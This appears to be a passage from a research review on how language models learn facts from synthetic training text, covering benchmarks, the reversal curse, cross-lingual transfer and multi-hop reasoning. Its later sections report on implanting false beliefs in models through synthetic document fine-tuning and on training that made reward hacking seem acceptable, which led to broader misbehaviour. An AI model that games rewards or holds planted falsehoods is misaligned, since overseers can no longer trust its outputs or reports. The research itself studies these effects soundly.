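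A model might answer multiple-choice questions correctly with only a vague familiarity with the articles, so Yang and colleagues also asked for summaries. They gave instruction-tuned versions of the students only a title and an author. GPT-4 then counted the false claims and the true, important claims in each summary. When asked for more detail, the student trained on raw articles added mostly false claims, while the EntiGraph student added true, important claims with a small increase in false ones.

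Yang repeated the experiment on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, totalling only 124,000 tokens. Training on up to 32 million tokens of EntiGraph text raised accuracy on the exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%. The gain is smaller than on QuALITY, but it shows that the method also works beyond stories and journalism.

Lin and colleagues make a more even comparison because they trained every student for the same number of steps. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and used two sets of questions. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial filings. The last column covers the FinanceBench questions that mainly require the model to find information. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

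| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, all | FinanceBench, information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42 | 6.00 | 3.93 |
| Source documents, repeated | 15.92 | 10.49 | 18.43 |
| Paraphrases | 25.74 | 17.64 | 43.87 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.87 | 17.16 | 44.23 |
| Active Reading | 63.33 | 26.83 | 66.18 |
| None, with the right documents in the prompt | 65.85 | 44.36 | 84.71 |

Repeating the source helped here, unlike in Yang and colleagues' test, but synthetic text from the same documents helped far more. On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading scored four times as high as repetition. The student with no further training (first row) answered only 7.42% of the questions correctly, even though it had probably been pretrained on these pages several times. Wikipedia is part of every mainstream model's pretraining data.

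Lin and colleagues tested whether Active Reading works better because its text contains more of the answers. They sampled 100 questions and had a 70B model judge whether the synthetic text contained what was needed to answer them. After 75 generated passages per document, most questions were answerable from any method's text. Question-answer pairs covered the most answers but taught the student less than Active Reading did. So the students trained on paraphrases and on question-answer pairs had read many answers that they could not give. Lin and colleagues think diversity makes the difference, because the more effective methods also produced less repetitive text. This is a correlation across only a handful of methods, but it agrees with the biography results.

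A larger source is harder to learn. When the Active Reading team added synthetic text covering 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored accuracy, but the team could not explain why. They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens from 6 million articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the benchmark from which SimpleWikiQA is drawn. This was about three times the original model's 7.3% and above the 17.1% of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but far below the 63% that Active Reading reached on a small set of documents.

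### Mixing questions and documents

Han and colleagues compared rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading and question-answer generation on QuALITY. They generated up to 700 million tokens to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every method levelled off below RAG, which scored 65.3%, even when a 70B model wrote the text. The best method finished 4.6% below RAG in relative terms.

Han and colleagues found that when the generator was as small as the student, the student learned more per token from question-answer pairs than from any kind of document. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite. Han and colleagues suspect that the results differed because their pairs included explanations, while Lin and colleagues' pairs contained only short answers. When Han and colleagues left the explanations out, their student did poorly. Their suspicion is plausible because the test also required the student to explain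 its choice before giving it.

Combining the three kinds of documents barely improved on Active Reading alone. Combining Active Reading documents with question-answer pairs worked much better. With equal amounts of each, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points each time the synthetic text doubled, reaching 67.0% at 700 million tokens. Mixtures with more of either one did worse. Focal Rewriting brought the final score to 68.2%, which is 2.9 percentage points (4.4% in relative terms) above RAG.

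In preliminary runs, accuracy was lower when the synthetic passages did not name the story or company they were about. The test questions name the article they refer to, so a student that has learned a plot without its title has no way to match the question to the plot.

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether elaborate generation methods are necessary. They use seven fixed prompts, which ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. On QuALITY they generated 455 million tokens, the same amount as Yang and colleagues. Across their benchmarks, the seven prompts matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading. They conclude that multi-stage methods can lose their advantage when the simple prompts are written carefully. Their prompts also produce a mix of questions and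 documents, so the result fits Han and colleagues' finding, although *SPA* did not include Han and colleagues' mixed recipe in its comparison.

Tang and colleagues also tested a student model on questions about 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The student answered 58.2% of the questions correctly after training on five rewritten versions of each passage, and 70.74% after training on 27. They found that methods which train the generator with reinforcement learning are efficient at such small scales, but that the output becomes less diverse as the amount grows, and the gains shrink. A ranking of methods at five versions per passage may therefore not hold at 500.

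### Medical questions and made-up stories

Documents and question-answer pairs about the same books worked better together than either did alone. Han and colleagues suspected that this was because documents mainly teach facts, while question-answer pairs mainly teach the student how to retrieve facts and reason towards an answer. If so, the questions would not have to be about the books.

One experiment kept the synthetic documents about the QuALITY articles but replaced the question-answer pairs with pairs about LongHealth, a set of long clinical documents. For the same amount of QuALITY text, a student model trained on this mix did better on QuALITY than one trained on the synthetic documents alone. The clinical questions contain nothing about the QuALITY articles, so the improvement cannot have come from extra facts about the source. The student that did best was trained on both documents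 and questions about QuALITY, which suggests that questions about the source teach facts as well.

The control's one weakness is that the medical pairs were added to the QuALITY text, so the student that received them trained on about twice as many tokens in total. The benefit is not knowledge of the stories, but some of it could come from the additional training rather than from practice at answering questions.

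Han and colleagues also compared the gradients that different texts produce, which are the directions in which training on each text would change a model's parameters. Question-answer pairs about stories and pairs about patients had a gradient similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between question-answer pairs and documents was at most 0.26, even when both were about the same source. So most of what a model learns from a question-answer pair seems to be independent of the pair's subject. But some of the similarity may just reflect the shared layout, since every pair has a question followed by an explanation and an answer.

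This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that training on questions about half of the people let a model use what it had read in the other half's biographies. The practice is valuable because a student needs to be able to retrieve what it has read. But a higher score on QuALITY then overstates how much the student has learned from QuALITY's articles. To measure only the facts it learned, one would have to compare it with another student that had the same practice on an unrelated source.

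### Compared with looking things up

Han and colleagues also ran the experiment with a second student, Qwen3 8B, and on the LongHealth and FinanceBench benchmarks. Their RAG system searched the source and put the eight most relevant passages into the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Student | Untrained, with RAG | Trained, closed-book | Trained, with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
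| QuALITY | Llama | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

The trained student beat RAG in five of the six settings, by 2.6% on average in relative terms. Some margins are small. LongHealth has 400 questions, so Llama's 1.2-point lead amounts to about five questions, and the FinanceBench test has only 150 questions.

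The comparison also favours the trained student because it had practised answering questions, while the RAG baseline used the model as it was before training. The last two columns compare the same trained student without and with access to the source. Access helped in all six settings, by 1.5 points for Llama on QuALITY but 9.1 on LongHealth. Training had evidently failed to store much of the clinical documents' content in the parameters in a usable form. Combining training on synthetic text with RAG gave the highest accuracy in this table, beating ordinary RAG by an average of 9.1% in relative terms.

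A RAG score can also understate what a reader could get from the source. Yang and colleagues' RAG system found the right article for 99.63% of the questions, but their untrained student still answered only 60.35% correctly, while GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the entire article in its prompt. A passage from the right article may not contain the information needed to answer the question, and small models are also weaker readers. The same problem affects Lin and colleagues' most impressive result, in which a model trained with Active Reading nearly matched an 8B model given the correct Wikipedia documents in its prompt. A 70B model given the same documents answered 90.55% of the questions correctly.

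Larger students need less synthetic text to catch up with RAG. For four Qwen3 models on QuALITY, Han and colleagues estimate the following amounts, as multiples of the size of the source:

| Parameters | Synthetic text needed to match RAG |
|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 813 times the source |
| 4 billion | 177 times |
| 8 billion | 142 times |
| 14 billion | 102 times |

The general trend is believable, since larger models can store more, but the exact figures are extrapolated from a line fitted to runs of up to 88 million tokens, around 50 times the source. For the smallest model, the line extends to about 16 times the largest amount tested. That extrapolation could be right only if accuracy kept rising at the same rate over the whole range, but every curve for a single method in the same paper eventually flattened.

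Training also takes more compute than building a search index. Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run would take 18.5 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, if the chip ran at its advertised peak speed throughout. That includes generating 700 million tokens with a 70B model. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured, training on 455 million tokens twice takes about 41 hours on eight H100s. They also spent over $5,000 generating 28 million tokens of question-answer pairs with GPT-4 Turbo, because each short batch of questions required a long article as input. A model trained on those pairs did about as well as one trained on EntiGraph's 455 million tokens.

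### What the scores measure

EntiGraph and the mixed recipe are best compared within Han and colleagues' study, where both had the same student and the same test. The 12-point gap between EntiGraph's 56.22% and the mixed recipe's 68.2% is not a reliable measure of how much more the mixed recipe taught, because the two scores come from studies with different setups. Yang and colleagues trained a base model, Llama 3 8B, on text by GPT-4 Turbo and showed it five worked examples before each question. Han and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model on text by other Llama models and gave it no examples. Even without any training on synthetic text, the two studies' RAG scores differ by 5 points on the same questions, which shows how much such choices matter.

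The two studies' results for EntiGraph also differ. Yang and colleagues saw steady improvement up to 455 million tokens, while Han and colleagues saw the improvement level off. The different student and generator models might explain this, but neither study varied them in a way that would test that explanation. FinanceBench scores are not comparable between papers either, because Lin and colleagues describe a set of 10,231 questions, while Han and colleagues used 150.

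QuALITY mainly tests two of the five levels in the example of Mara and Odo, restatement and combination within a single article. Some of its questions are about an author's attitude, which does not fit neatly into any level. The published scores pool all the questions, so a rise of 17 points could come mostly from details that the synthetic text stated explicitly. A question may happen to test reversal, but reversal is easier here than in an open question because the correct name is among the four options. The benchmark does not test whether a student can combine facts from different articles or transfer a skill to a new text.

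FinanceBench gives a rough idea of how the levels differ, because Lin and colleagues report the information questions separately. On those questions, the Active Reading student reached 78% of the score the untrained model got with the documents in its prompt. On the full set, which adds numerical and logical reasoning, it reached 60%. Training on synthetic text therefore came closer to matching access to the documents when the student only had to recall the answer than when it also had to reason.

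## Which consequences of a text must be written out before a model learns them?

The simplest way to separate recall from reasoning is to train a model on one sentence and ask it about something that follows from that sentence alone.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", and for others the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. When a question followed the training order, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

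Larger models, a larger dataset, and examples of other celebrities in both orders did not help. But a model such as GPT-4 makes the inference easily when the sentence is in its prompt.

The training loss accounts for much of this. A model trained on "Mara is married to Odo" learns to predict "Odo" after "Mara is married to", but nothing in the loss rewards predicting "Mara" after "Odo". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Under the theorem's assumptions, a network trained only on forward relations gives the correct answer to a reversed question exactly the same score as every wrong one.

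*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines reversal through the inverse relation, because swapping two names does not always give a valid inference. "Mara employs Odo" reverses to "Odo works for Mara", and a model would be wrong to conclude "Odo employs Mara".

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because they did not know what GPT-4 was trained on, but web text probably mentions Tom Cruise's mother mostly in sentences that name him first. The problem matters more for a small source corpus than for general knowledge, because a fact in a company manual may appear in only one order, while famous facts often appear in both.

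### What the training text has to contain

Other training methods reduce the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, so that a model would also read "Odo to married is Mara". This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one version of the celebrity test, where Llama scored 0%.

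Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined why such methods work. In one, the model reads a copy of the sentence with a gap ("___ is married to Odo") before the full sentence, so it has already read "Odo" when it predicts "Mara". This raised reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities from near zero to 45.0%. When the researchers never blanked out the first name, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check. So the model had to practise predicting the name that the reversed question asks for.

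They also looked for signs that the model stored a fact and its reverse as a single entry. The model's internal state for a fact was far from its state for the reverse, and a linear classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stored them separately, although a linear classifier could miss a more complicated connection.

One dataset had 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations. The training data included about 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction still scored near zero on the missing reversals, so thousands of examples of reversed facts did not teach them to reverse a new one.

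Rewording a sentence in synthetic data is therefore not enough if every version keeps the same order. A generator that writes "Odo's wife is Mara" supplies the missing examples without changing the training method, but it has to do so for every fact.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting all or a large part of the same training set into its prompt. Most of the tests used nonsense words to rule out help from pretraining.

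| Test | Example | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversal | Given a description, pick the right name out of four | Near perfect | Near zero |
| Nonsense reversal | "femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Better than fine-tuning, by a smaller margin | Weaker |
| Syllogism | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Much better than fine-tuning | Above chance |
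| Held-out category | The text gives only a category's parent; infer everything else about it | Little better than fine-tuning | Poor |

The near-zero score reflects a strong bias towards certain names as well as a failure to infer the right name from the description. With four names to choose from, random guessing would score 25%, and the model scored about that before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored worse than guessing because it gave the highest probability to names it had been trained to predict, whatever the description.

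The held-out categories came from a larger invented world of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects. Its 2,200 training documents describe, for example, "gruds" (dogs) as a type of "abmes" (mammals), which are "rony" (warm-blooded). With fine-tuning alone, the model scored above chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it could also infer the answer from related facts. A model that has read that eagles have wings may link eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles". A source corpus with many related facts may therefore need fewer reversals written out than a list of isolated facts.

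Reasoning from the prompt has limits too. Performance on the celebrity test dropped significantly when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The comparison covers only two sizes of one model from 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

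### Training on the consequences

A model can often infer from its prompt what it fails to infer from its parameters, so Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out the inferences and then fine-tuned on the facts and inferences together. They used one prompt to get rewordings and consequences of a single sentence, and another, containing the whole training set, to get what followed from one document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well on reversed facts about celebrities as putting the original facts in the prompt. It often did better on the invented categories, though held-out categories remained hard.

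Deductive closure training, the method by which Akyürek and colleagues train a model on its own filtered inferences, is an earlier form of this remedy. The model also writes statements that contradict the starting text. For the filtering, it estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method picks the most probable consistent set:

$$T^\star = \arg\max_{T}\; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j).$$

Here $t_j$ is the truth value (true or false) assigned to statement $j$, $p(t_j)$ is the probability the model gives to that value, and $c(T)$ is 1 if the assigned values are consistent with every implication and contradiction and 0 otherwise.

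Suppose the model gives "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" a probability of 0.6, but gives its consequence "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji" only 0.1. Calling the first statement true and the second false has the highest product, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but is inconsistent. Of the consistent options, calling both false has the highest product, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for calling both true. The method therefore rejects both statements, so an implausible consequence can expose an error in a plausible starting text. When the source is trusted, the researchers fix the starting text as true and discard only statements that conflict with it.

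Llama 2 7B answered 2.2% of reversed questions correctly after plain fine-tuning on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, and 48.3% after deductive closure training. On invented people, deductive closure training raised accuracy from 3.0% to 15.7% for facts with the description first and from 3.7% to 10.7% for facts with the name first. The method used a general prompt for implications, and in many cases the model evidently did not write the reversal or did not learn it.

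Another test gave the model new facts that change the answers to other questions. For example, if the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murthy. After plain fine-tuning on ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of such questions correctly. Accuracy reached 41.7% when the model first recalled related facts and then wrote out what followed from combining them with the new ones. With 1,000 new facts, the best version scored 15.4%, against 4.1% for plain fine-tuning. These consequences lie in $\mathrm{Cn}(S \cup K)$, so part of the improvement came from knowledge the model already had.

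### Did the pipeline generalise, or the student?

If a generator writes "Odo's wife is Mara" and the student can then name Odo's spouse, the pipeline as a whole has generalised, but the student may only have memorised that sentence.

Lampinen and colleagues describe writing out a text's consequences and training on them as a form of "learning by thinking", which makes existing information more usable. That description is reasonable when one model does both, as Llama 2 did in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments. Afterwards, it could answer questions that it had failed before. If an organisation only wants correct answers, it doesn't matter whether the writing or the training produced them.

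Whether a model needs a consequence written out matters for questions nobody anticipated. Lampinen and colleagues' prompt for single sentences gives an example of a reversal, in which "trillips are taller than zax" implies that zax are shorter than trillips. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt tailored to the reversal test "could trivially re-generate all the test examples". A high score on that test may then be due more to the person who wrote the prompt than to the student model. Writing out every consequence also becomes impractical. A thousand facts have at most a thousand reversals but 499,500 pairs. Most pairs imply nothing new, but someone has to find those that do, which is even harder when the facts are in separate documents.

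A direct test would be to write out a type of consequence for some entities and withhold it for others. Existing results of this kind suggest that practice can teach a model to retrieve what it has read, but not to reverse it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on questions about half of their invented people, and the models could answer questions about the other half. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models did not learn to reverse new facts from thousands of examples.

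### Indirect questions about implanted facts

Questions far removed from the original statement are harder to anticipate when generating training text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used such questions to test synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, textbooks and other documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Most were false, so correct prior knowledge would conflict with the implanted answer. For each claim they generated 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

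One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers measured how far it spread in three ways:

- a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- a question about a consequence, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery;
- a rough estimate that depends on the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. The trained models used most of the claims in all three kinds of test. A prompt asserting the claim also worked well, but models that had only read the prompt often abandoned the claim when challenged. The trained models usually defended it through four rounds of debate.

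Implanted claims were less robust when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Classifiers applied to the models' internal states could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

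The most relevant result for synthetic data comes from Slocum and colleagues, who kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts produced them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions about a fact as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect questions. A test with only direct questions would have missed this difference.

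They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with what it has already learned. But such documents are also likely to state more of the claim's consequences. Each claim started as a description several paragraphs long that already included possible implications, and a generator writing thousands of documents about hot ovens may well mention that they wear out sooner. To test whether the student made that inference itself, one would have to remove every passage about oven wear, train on the rest, and ask about maintenance budgets again.

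Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. They then prompted it with new facts that no training document had covered. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model used most types of fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about the fact being tested. It must have worked out those consequences itself, but the fact was in its prompt, so the result does not show that a model can do the same with a fact stored in its parameters.

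The share of simple questions on which the model acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. Part of this rise came from the model citing the prompt less often, since the original model almost always did so when it used a fact. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not citing the prompt, and warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure less trustworthy.

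"Belief" in these studies means acting as if something were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether training implanted a belief is about as hard as checking any of a model's other beliefs, and that the model might be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues did find one difference from role-play. Models told to pretend that a claim was true often dropped it when told to scrutinise their reasoning, while trained models mostly did not.

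Even if a model endorses a claim when challenged, the claim may not affect what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) as acceptable. The model endorsed this view, even when challenged, but later training that taught it to reward hack still made it misbehave more broadly. Putting the same idea in the prompt during that later training prevented the broader misbehaviour. Documents could steer later learning when they created a new association, but not reliably when they had to override an existing one.

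### Facts learned in one language

A student that has only memorised a sentence will fail a test that asks for the same fact in another language. If it has read "Odo was born in Lund" only in English, a question in Arabic shares almost no words with the training text. A person who knows both languages would hardly call the answer an inference, because the meaning is the same.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented facts about births and deaths. They expressed the facts in two artificial languages, which used different sentence templates but the same names, cities and years. The models recalled more than 99% of the facts when tested in the language each fact had appeared in during training. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%.

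To explain this, the researchers compared the models' internal states for the same fact in both languages. Their unification score is, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the states for one fact in each language and sim measures their similarity, so a score near 1 means that the model represents the fact alike in both. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages. Facts carried over only when the model had formed shared representations, which happened early in training or not at all.

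The model shared less between languages when it could tell them apart more easily, and when the language was a stronger clue to the answer, as when Spanish texts mostly mention Spanish cities. Changing either property of the data changed the accuracy, so the link is more than a correlation. In one variant, adding more sentence templates improved transfer, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not. Names were spelled the same across the languages, which made the test easier than it would be between English and Arabic.

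Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, ran a more realistic test with 2,048 invented facts, which they added to ordinary web text in different amounts for each language. They then fitted

$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count how often the model read a fact in languages $A$ and $B$. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ gives the value of a reading in the other language. For English and Arabic it averaged 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters, so one reading in the language of the question was worth about 110 in the other. For a model with 7 billion parameters the figure was 5.9%.

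The failure occurs even without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token IDs, and essentially nothing carried over between them. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary raised the value of a reading to 12.6%, a large improvement but still far from full sharing. It is safer for a generator to write each fact in every language in which people will ask about it.

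In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) also found little transfer of real facts, even in a model trained on both languages. They continued pretraining an English model on Persian text after removing every sentence that mentioned the people and places in their test. Most facts the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. Scores were much higher when the wrong options were easy to rule out, because a model can match a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing where the person was born. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over.

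## Can a model combine facts it learned from separate documents?

A reversed or translated fact comes from a single sentence, but a two-hop question needs facts from two sentences, which in a firm's files may be in documents that have nothing else in common. Suppose one document says that Mara is married to Odo and another says that Odo was born in Lund. If a student model can combine facts, it can answer "Where was Mara's spouse born?" without having read a text that mentions both Mara and Lund. If it can't, a generator has to find every useful pair of documents and write out what follows from them.

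### How the test works

The tester first asks for each fact separately ("Who is Mara's spouse?" and "Where was Odo born?") and then asks the combined question. If the student misses one of the single questions, it hasn't learned the material, and its failure on the combined question is no evidence about combining. Even good students lose points this way. A student that knows each fact with a probability of 80%, independently, knows both only 64% of the time, so it would score just 64% even if it combined facts perfectly. One remedy is to count only the cases where the model got both single facts right. The share of these that it fails to combine is the compositionality gap:

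$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{combined answer right} \mid \text{both single answers right}).$$

The tester can let the student write a chain of thought, so that it can recall the facts one at a time, or require an immediate answer. Without a chain of thought, the network has to find Odo and then use Odo to find Lund before it writes anything, which researchers call latent reasoning. Allowing a chain of thought is fine if only correct answers matter, but the latent version is a stricter test of whether training has connected the two facts in the parameters.

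Real facts make poor test material because a model can often get the answer without combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is supposed to combine the fact that she was born in 1984 with the fact that the United States hosted that year's Games. But her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, and the United States is a sensible guess for almost any question about countries. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

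A model can sometimes answer a question meant to require two facts by knowing only one. To name the currency of the country where Akira Kurosawa was born, for example, it needs to know that Japan uses the yen, but it can guess Japan from the sound of the name. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, checked for this by deleting either the name or the first relation from each question and dropping the question if the model still got it right. Such filters help, but outside researchers can't search a commercial model's undisclosed pretraining text, so they can't rule out that the answer appeared there directly.

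### Two invented facts

To remove that doubt, Balesni and colleagues invented the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each made up of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. They wrote each fact as a question and answer in 30 different wordings, and put the two facts of a triplet in separate training documents. For 450 triplets, the training data also included the question that combines both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both directly and with a chain of thought, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts.

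The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on combined questions about the 243 triplets when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen had about the same loss on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones, so they gave the right city no extra probability. The training data had included 13,500 direct answers to combined questions (450 triplets in 30 wordings), but training on these did not enable the models to answer directly about new triplets.

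Writing out the reasoning did not automatically let the model combine facts. When Balesni and colleagues removed worked examples of step-by-step reasoning from Llama's training data, the model could still recall the individual facts but became much worse at combining them, even when it wrote out its steps. This is a reason to include question-answer pairs with explanations in synthetic data.

The layer in which a model stores each fact doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. A transformer passes a question through a stack of layers in a fixed order. If "Odo was born in Lund" is stored in an earlier layer than "Mara is married to Odo", the network identifies Odo too late to look up his birthplace. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50%, not near chance. The researchers also forced the right order by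 training the first facts (such as the marriage) into the lower layers and the second facts (such as the birthplace) into the middle ones, and direct answers stayed near chance. Rewarding Llama for representing the spouse internally while it read the question didn't help with new triplets.

Llama could answer some of the combined questions directly when both facts had always appeared in the same training document. This is limited evidence of combining because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model trained on documents containing both "Russ" and "Showing" may simply learn to associate the two. The result still suggests a use for synthetic text, which can bring together facts that the source keeps apart. But the facts may need to be close to each other. When facts about ten other triplets separated them, accuracy fell to chance, although Llama still assigned the correct answers a higher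 probability than random ones.

The more convincing success involved combining one invented fact with one real one. For example, Llama learned that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. Across 17 datasets of this kind, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions directly. If it had combined the facts perfectly, it would have answered roughly 65%, more than three times as many. No shortcut explains the 20%, because the people are invented and the model could not have already seen them linked to the answers.

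To answer "In which country was Odo born?", a model must combine the town, which it learned from the source corpus, with the town's country, which it learned in pretraining. "Where was Mara's spouse born?" requires two new facts from the corpus, and all four models failed on this kind of question. Balesni and colleagues had no explanation for why results differed between the two kinds of question.

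### People who never appear in a combination

Fine-tuning comes late in a model's training, so a model might still learn to combine facts during pretraining. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch. They took Allen-Zhu and Li's design of 100,000 people with invented biographies and gave each person one friend and one enemy. Half of the people were exposed, meaning the pretraining text could include combined facts about them. The other half were held out and appeared only in ordinary biographies. Each person's friend and enemy came from the same half as that person, so no held-out person appeared in a combined fact, even as somebody's friend or enemy.

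Karmim and colleagues trained each model on five versions of everyone's biography, plus extra text about the exposed people in one of nine formats or mixtures of formats. They then fine-tuned the models on combined questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested them without a chain of thought on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people. The table shows accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model with 124 million parameters in six of the nine conditions.

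| Extra text about exposed people | Example | Combined questions, exposed | Combined questions, held out | Single facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as database entries | Marcus Halloway / birthday / June 14, 1967 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Implicit sentences | "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Explicit sentences | "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
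| Implicit database entries | Marcus Halloway / friend's birth city / Ashford | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Explicit database entries | Marcus Halloway / friend / Delia Crane / birth city / Ashford | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| All four combined formats | As above | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The other three conditions were further mixtures, which scored between 0.68 and 0.71 for exposed people and 0.01 for held-out people.

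Missing facts do not explain why the model failed to combine facts about held-out people. In three of the nine conditions, recall of single facts about these people fell below 0.5, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. But when Karmim and colleagues counted only cases where the model got both single facts right, success was still 0.00 in every condition. Models with up to 774 million parameters, trained without the extra text, did no better on held-out people.

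The 0.76 is weaker evidence of combining facts than it appears, because the model had probably already read many of the answers during pretraining. An implicit sentence states the combined fact outright, and the pretraining text drew such sentences from all the exposed people, including those in the test. The test questions were new in fine-tuning, but the model could answer many of them by recalling those sentences. Three-hop questions support this reading, because no format stated their answers and accuracy on them stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

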